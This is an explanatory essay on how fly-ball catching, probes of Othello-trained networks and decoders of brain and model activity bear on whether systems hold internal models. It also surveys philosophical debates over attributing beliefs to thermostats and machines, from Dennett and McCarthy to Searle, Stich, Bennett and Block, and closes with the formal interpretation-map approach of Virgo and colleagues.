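The tangent then rises at a constant rate. The rise slows down if she stands too far back and speeds up if she stands too far forward. The table gives tan γ for a ball that flies for four seconds at 10 metres per second, with g rounded to 10.

| Time | At the landing point | 5 m too far back | 5 m too far forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 2 s | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
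| 3 s | 1.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

A fielder can catch a fly ball by running forward when the ball's apparent rise slows and back when it speeds up, a strategy researchers call *optical acceleration cancellation*. For balls hit to one side, McBeath and colleagues proposed in 1995 that fielders run so that the ball appears to trace a straight line. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* points out that neither strategy requires the fielder to predict anything about the ball's future location.

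Fink, Foo and Warren tested these strategies in 2009 by changing a virtual ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. Someone who had predicted the landing point from normal physics should then run to the wrong place, while someone following a visual cue should keep adjusting. The results fit optical acceleration cancellation, combined with a rule that keeps the ball's horizontal direction constant, better than McBeath's strategy. Fink and his colleagues also judged the results inconsistent with prediction from a model of the ball's flight.

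A different test gave the opposite answer. The cancellation strategy works for any constant gravity, since changing g changes the rate at which tan γ rises but not its steadiness. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, therefore varied gravity in virtual reality. They compared the cue-based strategy with a model in which the fielder estimates the remaining flight time as

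2sγ̇ / (gθ)

where s is the ball's real size, θ its apparent size and γ̇ the rate at which γ changes. This is the formula for the start of the flight. A fielder who knows the ball's real size can get its distance from its apparent size. The distance and γ̇ give its upward speed, and g determines how long a ball with that speed stays up.

Twelve people took part, and the analysis used data from 11. Each tried 900 times to intercept a ball launched from 40 metres away, with simulated gravity at Earth's strength or 10 per cent above or below it. Someone who assumed Earth's gravity when it was 10 per cent stronger would expect a 3.5-second flight to last 3.85 seconds. She would run back, expecting the ball to land about four metres beyond its true landing point. The participants seem to have made a much smaller error of this kind. Their paths fitted an assumed gravity that was a weighted average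 of Earth's (19 per cent) and the simulated value (81 per cent), which reduces the overestimate to about 0.06 seconds, or 0.7 metres. Under stronger gravity they moved away from the ball, whereas people using the cue-based strategy would have moved forward. Adding adjustable parameters to that strategy did not remove the mismatch.

The ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight, and participants pressed a button when they thought it had come down. Their timing errors were consistent with giving Earth's gravity a weight of about one half, so they apparently relied more on stored knowledge when they could no longer see the ball. However, the ball's size, which is also in the formula, had only a marginal effect on how they ran. Participants also received no feedback, whereas real fielders get it whenever they drop a ball.

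Aguado and López-Moliner say that the two explanations are nearly indistinguishable under normal gravity, so their results don't necessarily contradict those of Fink and his colleagues. Aguado and López-Moliner's model also uses visual cues throughout the run, so the disagreement is about whether the runner combines those cues with any stored information. The answer may depend on the task, since Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) found in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* that optical acceleration cancellation does not explain how people judge whether they can reach a ball.

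A cue-based rule can also be only an observer's summary. *Computational elements of natural vision* describes a model of catching as *optimal feedback control*, which chooses movements by weighing uncertainty and continually corrects the movements. It offers this model to explain why fielders seem to follow different rules in different situations. If so, a path that fits a simple rule does not show that the fielder uses the rule, and the same limit applies to paths that fit a prediction.

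### What a decoder can show

In these experiments, researchers mostly infer what is inside a system from its behaviour. Neuroscientists can also record brain activity and train a *decoder*, a program that estimates something about the world from the recording. If a decoder can estimate a rat's position from the activity of its brain cells, that shows only that an experimenter can recover the position, not that the cells represent it. Similarly, only an observer could work out the size of the draught from the log of the thermostat's heater.

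Romain Brette pressed this objection in 2019 with the example of a cell in the visual system that might respond equally to a dim vertical bar and a bright tilted one. An experimenter who keeps the brightness fixed can read the tilt from the cell's firing, but the rest of the brain cannot rely on brightness staying fixed. In the same year, J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein named the disputed inference "the decoder's dictum" and rejected it. Monaco and Hwang (2022), in *Neurodynamical Computing at the Information Boundaries of Intelligent Systems*, blame a wider habit of viewing the animal from outside, as a device that turns inputs into outputs.

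One reply is to allow only very simple decoders, such as weighted sums, which another brain cell could presumably compute. This makes it more plausible that the brain can use the information, but doesn't show that it does. A better reply is to compare the decoder's errors with the animal's behaviour. If a rat turns the wrong way on exactly the trials when the decoder gets its position wrong, the activity is probably related to the turn, though both might depend on a third factor. An experimenter can rule that out by changing the activity and checking whether the rat behaves as if it were somewhere else.

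Even a high decoding score may reveal little about the system under study. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing each decoder with a "floor", the score achievable from a simple summary of the system's input alone. Chen and colleagues trained decoders to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of Llama-2-Chat, a language model, with accuracies of 94 to 98 per cent. Garg found that a classifier that saw only the text of the conversations scored 92 to 98 per cent. The decoders' accuracy therefore does not show whether the language model represents these facts about its users.

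### The Othello board inside a network

Experimenters can record and change any internal quantity in an artificial network. The best-known case involves Othello, a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc's colour therefore depends on who placed it and on the moves made since.

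In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network of the kind behind chatbots to continue lists of Othello moves. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, but never showed it a board or gave it the rules. Its preferred next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check whether it had memorised games, they trained another network on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves. The second network's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

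They then trained *probes*, which are decoders for networks, to read the colour of each square from the internal activity. Simple linear probes got more than 20 per cent of the squares wrong, but a slightly more complex kind got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes also work if, instead of black or white, they classify discs as "mine" or "yours" from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is. These probes were up to 99.6 per cent accurate. Garg calculated that a classifier that knows who placed each disc but ignores all colour changes would reach only 81 per cent on this version of the task, so the probes must be detecting more than who placed each disc.

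*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the network to a crow that calls out legal moves during a game and has laid out two kinds of seed in the pattern of the board. Swapping one seed would test whether the crow's calls depend on the seeds. Li and colleagues ran the equivalent test on the network by altering its activity until the probe indicated a different colour for one square, then comparing the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed. Without the intervention, the average was 2.68.

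Li and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 Othello boards that no legal game could produce and found an average of 0.06 errors per board, which memorised positions can't explain. Nanda and colleagues achieved similar results more simply, by adding a fixed pattern of activity for "mine", "yours" or "empty".

The network therefore uses its internal representation of the board at least some of the time. However, Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game it often computes the right set of legal moves before the stage of processing at which the probes can read the whole board correctly. A shortcut may be enough when few squares are empty. Altering the board representation still changed the predicted moves in these late positions, which suggests that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves.

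### How far the board model extends

The basic finding extends to other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, studied seven language models and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. A probe trained on one game could alter the network's representation of the board in the other game almost as effectively as a probe trained on that other game. The networks had apparently learned to track the board in largely the same way for both games.

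Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks trained on Othello also rely on the board when they learn something new. They gave every board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1 and trained each network further on a few examples. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that relies on the board should give those sequences the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a network of the type Li and colleagues used scored 0.70, and a network with no Othello training scored 0.71. On a companion test of whether networks treat different boards differently, the Othello-trained network scored 0.62 and the network without Othello training scored 0.84.

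Vafa and colleagues also trained another type of network to reconstruct the board. It often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. They conclude that such a network often recovers only "enough of" the board to work out which moves are legal.

This is compatible with the intervention results, because those experiments measured only legal moves, the task the networks were trained on. Failure on a new task also doesn't prove that the information is missing, because further training may exploit other features that are easier to use. The results do count against the idea that the network has a general-purpose internal board that it uses for every task involving the game.

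A network trained on random games makes errors about the rules even on its own task. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1 per cent by move 58. Networks trained on championship games do much worse in unfamiliar conditions. The paper cites earlier work by Vafa's group in which such a network accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of the network's moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid.

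*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found a similar weakness in chess by trying to make networks play illegal moves. The networks that had seemed most reliable failed more often after random legal openings unlike those in their training games. Human experts choose sensible moves, so a network trained on their games can appear to know the rules as long as the positions are close to ones experts would reach.

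Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts planets' orbits also models the forces that produce them. They trained the network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and looked for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The network's predictions fitted a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. A system given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time. The network could therefore predict the orbits without a usable model of the forces, much as a fielder can reach a ball by following a visual cue.

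## Beliefs attributed by an observer: the intentional stance

The experiments with fielders and Othello networks investigated what happens inside a system. An observer can often predict what a system will do next without knowing this. She can work out what it wants and what it has had a chance to learn, and predict that it will act sensibly. Dennett based a theory of belief on this method, arguing in *True Believers* that a system is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" if the method predicts its behaviour reliably and in many situations.

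### Three stances

Dennett compared three ways of predicting what something will do. An observer who takes the *physical stance* finds out what the thing is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of nature. A cook does a simple version of this when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. An observer who takes the *design stance* ignores the materials and assumes the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its setting, without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. An observer who takes the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act on them.

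Each step away from physics makes prediction easier but adds an assumption. A prediction from the design stance fails if the clock is broken, and predicting what a clock pumped full of liquid helium will do requires going back to physics. The intentional stance also assumes that the system is reasonably rational. A chess player who knows nothing about her computer opponent's circuits or program can still predict its move by looking for the best reply to her last one. She may not be able to pick out a single move, but she can usually narrow dozens of legal moves to about half a dozen serious ones.

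Dennett's basic rule is to attribute the beliefs and desires the system ought to have. For beliefs, this means the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. A woman in a crowded room normally knows who is standing next to her, but not the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, although she could easily count them. For desires, an observer starts with basic ones such as survival, food and comfort, then adds desires for whatever the system believes is a good way of getting them.

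False beliefs need a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on a bar stool may still be right that he is in a bar, that the stool is a yard away and that he seems to see a snake. Very specific desires usually need language. An observer could hardly attribute a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy to a creature that could not ask for them.

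These rules are easy to apply to a thermostat with its dial at 20 °C. The observer attributes to it the desire that the room be at 20 °C. When the room cools to 19 °C, she attributes to it the belief that the room is too cold and predicts that the heater will come on. If someone puts a lamp under the thermostat, she can attribute to it the false belief that the room is warmer than it is, and explain this belief by the lamp's warming of the strip.

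### The lectern and the Martians

Dennett argued that belief is perfectly objective, but that an observer can discern it only by adopting the predictive strategy and can confirm it only by how well the strategy works. His thesis keeps something from each of two views that many people assume are the only options: that belief is an internal fact, or that it is a matter of interpretation, like having style.

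The obvious danger with the intentional stance is that it works on everything. Dennett's example was the lectern in his lecture room. If we assume that the lectern is rational, believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. The worry about triviality therefore also applies to attributed models.

Dennett excluded the lectern because the intentional stance adds no predictive power in its case. Everyone already knew it would stay where it was, and he had chosen its beliefs and desires to fit that. With people, animals and many computers, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict behavior.

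This answer seems to make belief depend on the observer's ignorance. An engineer doesn't need the intentional stance to predict a thermostat, and a good enough physicist wouldn't need it to predict a person. Dennett thought it would be intolerable if something were a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. To show that his view avoids this, he used an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so intelligent that people seem as simple to them as thermostats do to engineers. They can predict every movement on Wall Street from the motions of particles, without thinking of anybody as wanting to buy or sell.

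Dennett replied that these Martians would still miss something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and correctly predict each movement of his fingers and vocal cords. He could have placed the same order with countless other movements, or a different broker could have placed it, and the market would have gone on in the same way. In all these cases somebody orders the shares, which an observer who sees only particles would miss. Dennett compared this to failing to notice that many different devices can serve as an engine's spark plug.

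He then imagined a contest in which a Martian and a human hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her questions show that the caller will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but he has to calculate every event on the way, including the car slowing down at a junction five miles away and so avoiding a collision, and the human's success without these calculations would look like magic to him.

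Dennett pointed out a flaw in his own story. A Martian who bets against a human already treats the human as having beliefs and wanting to win. He concluded that intelligent beings who communicate and make predictions can't avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves and one another, even if they can also take the physical stance. A member of his audience in Oxford objected that the Martian could also use physics to predict the human's prediction. Dennett agreed, but said the Martian would still be baffled that a lump of matter with so little information about the car had produced a true sentence about it.

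The patterns are imperfect, because people forget things, get tired and deceive themselves. Dennett thought that when someone seems to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs she has. He also thought two interpretations might work equally well, though he expected this to matter little in practice for people. He returned to what makes such patterns real in a later paper, "Real Patterns".

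The Martian argument is strong for stockbrokers but much weaker for thermostats, because an engineer who knows a thermostat's two switching temperatures doesn't seem to miss any pattern in its behavior.

### Rewiring the thermostat

Dennett conceded that he had gone too far in attributing beliefs about the room and the boiler to the thermostat, since it has no concept of either. He suggested replacing the specific terms in those beliefs with letters, so that the thermostat can believe that A is too F or too G, and that it should do K if it wants A to be more F. The same control mechanism, attached to a different sensor and output, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

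| | In a house | In a water tank | On a train |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The room | The tank | The train |
| F | Warm | Full | Fast |
| G | Cold | Empty | Slow |
| K | Turn on the boiler | Open the inlet | Open the throttle |

The mechanism fits every column equally well. The thermostat's belief is about a particular boiler only because somebody has connected the thermostat to that boiler. Likewise, the running total in the integral controller discussed earlier could be about sunlight in a room or a leak in a tank.

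Suppose an engineer gives the thermostat more connections to the world. It gets an eye that recognises when people are shivering and an ear so that they can tell it they are cold. It also gets enough knowledge of geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It chooses its fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each belief-like state now has more causes and more effects, so the engineer can no longer move the device to a train and expect it to work. Dennett argued that as such additions accumulate, fewer and fewer interpretations fit, until in practice only one is left.

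The rich device's internal state and its environment constrain each other. If the engineer holds the device in one internal state, it will work properly only in a very specific environment. If she leaves its state free and moves it somewhere new, its sensors will detect the change and put it into a different state that suits the new place. People describe this close fit by saying that the system contains a representation of its environment, or that one is implicit in its organisation.

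In principle, even a human being's organisation fits more than one interpretation of her beliefs. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid people there call water has a different chemical composition. Someone who changed places with her double overnight would never notice. Dennett therefore thought that a person's beliefs about her boiler concern the one in her cellar because she is connected to it, and that much the same is true of the thermostat's beliefs.

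Dennett concluded that no single addition turns a device that merely switches a boiler into one that truly represents the world. The thermostat's representation is minimal, a household robot's would be more demanding, and a person's is so demanding that almost no other surroundings could replace her own. He also warned that this difference in degree is so enormous that understanding the inside of a thermostat reveals very little about the inside of a person.

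This is why Dennett doesn't fit neatly into a division between internal and attributed models. On his attribution-first view, the states that an observer interprets as representations are inside the system and have physical effects there, but they count as representations only because the observer can predict the whole system's behavior from the intentional stance. By this standard, whether the bend of the strip represents the temperature depends on whether the thermostat qualifies as an intentional system. Even if it does, the rewiring example shows how little content the representation would have.

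### McCarthy's reasons for ascribing beliefs

McCarthy came to a similar view as a programmer. He asked how to ascribe mental qualities to physical systems, whereas philosophers usually ask how to reduce mental qualities to physical ones. He called an ascription legitimate if it conveys the same information about a machine as it would about a person, even if it is of little use. Beliefs are easiest to ascribe to a machine whose workings are known, such as a thermostat, but ascribing them is most useful when the workings are largely unknown.

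McCarthy argued that ascribing beliefs to a program can help even a programmer who has its complete listing. He pointed out that the programmer usually can't observe the program's state at a given moment, and that a full simulation might run a billion times too slowly. She may also find a fault faster by identifying a false belief and then looking for the code responsible. His example was a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users. If it refuses to run somebody's program, it might believe that he has just had his turn, or that he has used up his quota. A programmer can often test these possibilities with little knowledge of how the system works inside.

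Talk of belief was even slightly useful when McCarthy's own heating went wrong. When it got too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A stuck valve had kept the controller from shutting off the hot water, and nothing in the system could detect the failure.

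McCarthy also wanted criteria for good ascriptions. He wrote B(s, p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. Choosing B means choosing an *interpretation map*, a function that assigns beliefs to each internal state, and later researchers have developed formal versions of this idea. The machine need not store the sentences, which belong to the observer's language. McCarthy judged the map as a whole:

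- The beliefs should be fairly consistent and include the obvious consequences of other beliefs.
- They should change in reasonable ways, for example in response to observations.
- The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals.
- If two maps account for the behaviour and the changes of state equally well, the one with fewer beliefs is better.

The last criterion rules out attributing beliefs to a stone that neither changes nor does anything. It excludes Dennett's lectern for the same reason, without relying on what an observer already knew. Complexity doesn't determine whether to attribute beliefs either, since McCarthy found it harder to ascribe them to cars than to thermostats, although cars are more complicated.

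On this account, a machine believes p if every reasonably good map assigns it that belief. McCarthy expected good maps to agree for most systems of practical interest, and he compared them to solutions of a cryptogram. A short coded message may have several solutions, but a long one almost never does. Dennett used the same comparison to explain why rival interpretations of a person are unlikely to work equally well.

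The thermostat is so simple that, like a very short cryptogram, it can be interpreted in more than one way. Besides ascribing three beliefs to it, McCarthy considered ascribing two, one about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He didn't think either interpretation was clearly better, though he preferred the second for discussing errors in the thermometer.

He also asked whether a thermostat still knows that the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace. He wanted to say yes, because saying so could help a person repair it. The example shows how his view differs from a purely predictive one. Someone who expected the furnace to come on would be wrong, but a repairer could still use the ascription to work out that the sensor works and the fault lies further along.

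### Searle on real and as-if intentionality

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. Jafarov (2019) lists three kinds that Searle distinguished: intrinsic, derived and as-if. A person's thought that the room is cold has intrinsic intentionality. The printed sentence "The room is cold" has derived intentionality, because it is about the room only through the people who use the language. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle describes the meaning of language as derived from the more basic intentionality of the mind or brain. A thermostat described as "thinking" the room is cold has only as-if intentionality, which means it has no intentionality.

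Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that people find it natural to say a door "knows" when to open or a thermostat "perceives" a change in temperature because tools are extensions of human purposes. He thought these were metaphors that prove nothing about the door or the thermostat. He also objected to McCarthy that a theory of the mind has to distinguish mental systems from others by something in the systems themselves. If the difference depended only on the observer, anyone could decide that people have no minds and that hurricanes do.

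Dennett answered the complaint about hurricanes by saying that people can choose whether to try the stance, but not whether it works, and that a forecaster learns little by treating a hurricane as an agent. He thought it was hopeless to try to separate things that really have beliefs from things that people merely find it convenient to treat as if they did. He also thought the stance works a little even in dubious cases. For example, an electrician once told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking the second best, and used this idea to protect Dennett's water pump.

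Searle's Chinese room thought experiment is harder to answer, because it assumes that prediction succeeds. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a large set of rules in English for matching Chinese symbols with others. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's. They could predict his answers well by assuming that somebody inside understands the stories, but he understands none of them.

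A common reply is that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rules and his notes, and that the whole system understands. This suits Dennett's criterion, since the predictions concern the whole system's answers. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle added that if suitable inputs and outputs with a program between them were enough for understanding, his stomach might count as understanding something too. But attributing beliefs to a stomach doesn't make its behaviour much easier to predict, so this comparison is a stronger objection to a theory of minds as programs than to Dennett's view.

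The remaining disagreement is about whether understanding involves anything that an observer taking the intentional stance cannot detect. Searle was sure that it does, because he could compare reading English with shuffling symbols. Nobody can make such a comparison from inside a thermostat. Searle also took McCarthy to mean that thermostats have beliefs in exactly the same sense as our spouses and children do, a stronger claim than McCarthy made. McCarthy said that the machines of his time had only a few mental qualities, and he wanted to ascribe each one separately.

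### Stich on rationality and usefulness

People are often irrational, which is a problem for a theory that attributes to a system the beliefs it ought to have. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a reprint of a much older essay, gives the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives a customer two cents too little change. The natural explanation is that he is bad at sums. No customer would conclude that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, and few would suspect him of theft. But a perfectly rational agent can't be bad at sums, so it seems that the stance can't describe his mistake.

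Stich found two responses in Dennett's writings. On the first, the intentional stance assumes ideal rationality, and an observer must return to the design or physical stance when someone seriously falls short of it. Stich considered this plainly wrong about ordinary mistakes, which people constantly describe in terms of belief. On the second, an observer can start from the ideal and make allowances for weak memory or poor reasoning. Dennett had once compared this to a rule that a game of chess is legal if it contains no more than a certain number of illegal moves. He later granted that people constantly correct their predictions using what they have learned about human failings, and in *True Believers* he recommended starting with perfect rationality and revising downwards.

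Evolution doesn't guarantee much rationality either. An animal that falls ill after eating one berry may do well to avoid everything that looks similar, even if most of its new beliefs about food are false. Stich also doubted that the question of what a system ought to believe always has an answer. He asked whether a frog ought to believe that an insect is flying past, that there is food there, or only that flicking its tongue will put something tasty in its mouth. So it is uncertain which belief to attribute to the frog, just as it is uncertain whether its cells represent bugs or small moving blobs.

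Stich argues instead that people measure others against themselves. To say that someone believes it is raining is to say that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead the speaker to say "It is raining". This explains why we can still attribute beliefs to people who make familiar mistakes. It also explains why we find some failures hard to accept. If a safety worker had memorised the instruction to evacuate when the red light flashes, and saw it flash while paying full attention, nobody would accept the excuse that evacuating never occurred to him, because we can't imagine ourselves failing in that way. By this standard a thermostat hardly qualifies as having beliefs, since its state leads to none of the other thoughts that a cold person has, such as where she left her jumper.

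This criticism damages Dennett's rules more than his thesis. An observer could predict people by assuming that they make the usual human mistakes, and her success would still be an objective fact. Stich also objects to treating beliefs as useful devices for prediction. He quotes earlier work in which Dennett called beliefs "idealized fictions" and said that whether the stance succeeds is a pragmatic matter. Dennett imagined two robots that act like a woman called Mary. One works just as she does and the other runs a quite different program, but an observer using the stance would attribute the same beliefs to all three.

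Stich thought that Dennett's own intuitions went against this. Dennett wanted to protect our status as believers and moral agents from almost anything that brain science might discover, but he allowed one exception. If some "people" turned out to be organic puppets that Martians controlled from a distance, we would stop treating them as believers. Yet the puppets would be as predictable as before, so what produces the behaviour seems to matter. Dennett could answer that the best prediction would treat the Martian as the agent and the puppet as its tool, but an observer who knew only the puppet would have no reason to predict that way.

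On Stich's own view, beliefs are internal states that cause behaviour, so neuroscientists might discover that brains contain nothing of the right kind and that nobody has ever believed anything. Dennett's view avoids this problem.

### Bennett on one mechanism and many

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett defends the intentional stance but not its use on thermostats. He considers a thermostat that closes its switch when its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens it at 70. A single mechanism explains why it switches at both temperatures, and this behavior is all that could be explained by saying that the thermostat wants the room to be at 68 degrees and does what it thinks will achieve this. Bennett concludes that the explanation in terms of belief is false, even if it is instructive.

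Bennett contrasts this with an animal looking for food. It may dig, climb, swim or keep still, and it may be responding to a smell, a sound or something it has seen. These episodes involve different senses and muscles, but in each one the animal had evidence that some action would get it food, and took that action. His *unity condition* therefore says that beliefs and desires are genuine only if they bring together a range of behaviour that no single mechanical generalisation covers.

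If one simple link between a fly's position and the tongue's movement controls every strike a chameleon makes, the condition gives a reason to treat the chameleon more like a thermostat than like a hunting wolf. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that an animal with only one way of catching flies might still have beliefs. Bennett replied that it might if it used many different clues to find them, but that if one kind of stimulus always produced one kind of movement, few people would insist on calling it thought. Donald Davidson worried that a discovery in physiology could take away an animal's beliefs. Bennett answered that what matters is whether there is a single mechanism, not whether anyone knows about it.

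Dennett made the same point with the stockbroker. The intentional stance is justified by revealing what physically different events have in common, and a single thermostat does not produce such varied events. McCarthy could respond that his three beliefs unify thermostats with metal strips and thermostats with digital sensors. But Bennett's condition concerns the behaviour of one system, not a class of devices, and calling them all thermostats would unify the class just as well.

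Dennett's enriched thermostat, which can see, hear and buy fuel from a dealer, would satisfy the unity condition. Bennett also accepts that the line between systems with and without beliefs is fuzzy, so he and Dennett disagree mainly about the simplest systems, where Dennett saw a minimal belief and Bennett sees none. Bennett's position fits better with Dennett's own reason for excluding the lectern, that the intentional stance has to add something.

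### Block's lookup table

Bennett's condition concerns patterns in what a system does, but Ned Block argued that no amount of behaviour is enough for intelligence. His 1981 paper, *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that holds an hour's typed conversation. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. When a person types a remark, the machine finds a conversation in the list that begins with that remark and types the next line. After each further remark, it finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the line that follows. Every reply is sensible, but Block held that the machine has no more intelligence than a toaster, and that the intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers.

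Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. By contrast, Dennett's criterion appears to count Block's machine as a believer, because an observer who credited it with beliefs about the conversation would predict it very well. Unlike a lectern, the machine also responds to a great many different remarks. Its place in the list even seems to count as a representation of the conversation so far, because that place determines the next reply. The immense list of actions that would satisfy Richens and colleagues' theorem about general agents is a machine of the same kind.

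A defender of Dennett can reply that the list would be too large to build. If the person chooses among a thousand possible remarks at each turn, twenty turns require 10⁶⁰ entries, while the Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms. Dennett noted that adding ten per cent more inputs or more words to a system tends to multiply its internal complexity many times. A brain is finite and fast, so it must use compact and flexible principles instead of a list. In practice, anything that converses well for an hour is very unlikely to be Block's machine.

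Block's argument was about what intelligence is, so he needed only the possibility of such a machine. If it existed, we could predict its behaviour from the intentional stance as well as we predict a person's, and Dennett would have to call it a believer or add a condition about its internal workings. Dennett's point about size makes behaviour good evidence of the right kind of mechanism. But it doesn't explain why the mechanism should matter, and under his official definition of a believer the mechanism is irrelevant.

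## The mathematics of attributing beliefs to a regulator

McCarthy thought that the beliefs an observer ascribes to a machine should change reasonably, but he never defined "reasonable". A small group of researchers has since tried to define it by asking when a machine's internal states change as the beliefs of a correct reasoner would. Their results help separate what the observer chooses from what the machine's workings determine. However, *Math for AI safety* (2026) still treats a precise definition of goals and beliefs as pending.

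### Interpretation maps

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) begin with an observer who chooses an interpretation map and a *model*. The interpretation map assigns a belief to each internal state of a machine, where a belief is a set of probabilities for the possible states of some hidden part of the world. The model is the set of assumptions about how the world works that the observer attributes to the machine.

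The interpretation is *consistent* if the beliefs change as Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, requires. Suppose the machine is in state y, receives the input s and moves to state y′. For every state h that the hidden part of the world might now be in, the observer checks that

probability of h according to y′ = (probability of h and s together according to y) / (probability of s according to y)

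A counter goes up by one when a tossed coin lands heads and down by one when it lands tails. An observer can interpret the counter as inferring which of two coins is being tossed, one that lands heads two times in three or one that lands tails two times in three. Heads are twice as likely with the first coin, so each head doubles the odds in its favour and each tail halves them. If the count starts at zero and the odds start even, a count of d stands for odds of 2^d to 1 in favour of the first coin. A count of 4 means 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94 per cent.

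Another machine in the 2021 paper stores the numbers of heads and tails separately. After seven heads and three tails, an observer can interpret it as having the same odds of 16 to 1, or as estimating the bias of a single coin. If the second interpretation starts with every bias equally likely, it now gives heads a probability of 8/12, or about 0.67. Both interpretations are consistent, and nothing about how the machine changes state favours either. Virgo and colleagues leave open whether something outside the machine, such as its designer's intention, could determine which is right.

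The beliefs about a coin that an observer attributes to the machine would be just as consistent if there were no coin and the machine were counting people who enter and leave a museum. Consistency depends only on the machine's own states and inputs.

More memory makes a consistent interpretation easier to find. If a machine recorded all its inputs, an observer could interpret it consistently under any model she liked, by assigning to each record the belief that a perfect reasoner would draw from it. All the reasoning would then be in her assignment of beliefs to records. Block's conversation machine passes the test because its place in the list records the conversation so far.

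Randomness makes interpretation harder. Suppose that any input might move a machine from any of its states to any other. All the possible new states follow the same previous belief and the same input, so they must all carry the same new belief. The machine then believes the same thing whatever happens. The probability of each transition makes no difference as long as it is above zero, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of jumping to any state at any time rules out every interesting interpretation. This is a problem for interpreting real devices, which all misfire occasionally. Virgo and colleagues expect that a similar condition could be found for approximate reasoning.

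### A thermostat with two beliefs

Virgo and colleagues' 2025 theorem about regulators uses possibilities instead of probabilities, so a belief is a set of states that the world might be in.

One example is a thermostat that works in steps. In each step, the room warms by 1 °C if the thermostat is on and cools by 1 °C if it is off. The thermostat then reads the new temperature. It switches off at 21 °C or above and on at 19 °C or below, and otherwise stays as it is.

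Each member of the good set G pairs a state of the device with a state of the room. Suppose the owner wants the room between 19 °C and 21 °C and doesn't care what the heater is doing. Then all six combinations of heater state (on or off) and temperature (19, 20 or 21 °C) are good. But some of them lead out of G in one step. For example, if the heater is on at 21 °C, the next temperature is 22 °C.

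A *regulating set* R is a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once it is inside. Here it contains four pairs:

R = {(on, 19), (on, 20), (off, 20), (off, 21)}

The system goes from (on, 19) to (on, 20), then to (off, 21), (off, 20) and back to (on, 19). A device is a *good regulator* if at least one regulating set exists, which depends on what the owner wants. If she wanted the temperature to stay at exactly 20 °C, no regulating set would exist, because the temperature changes at every step.

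An observer can read the device's beliefs off R by listing the temperatures that go with each of its states. "On" gets the belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" gets the belief that it is at 20 or 21. In symbols, the *belief map* ψ assigns to each device state x the set

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

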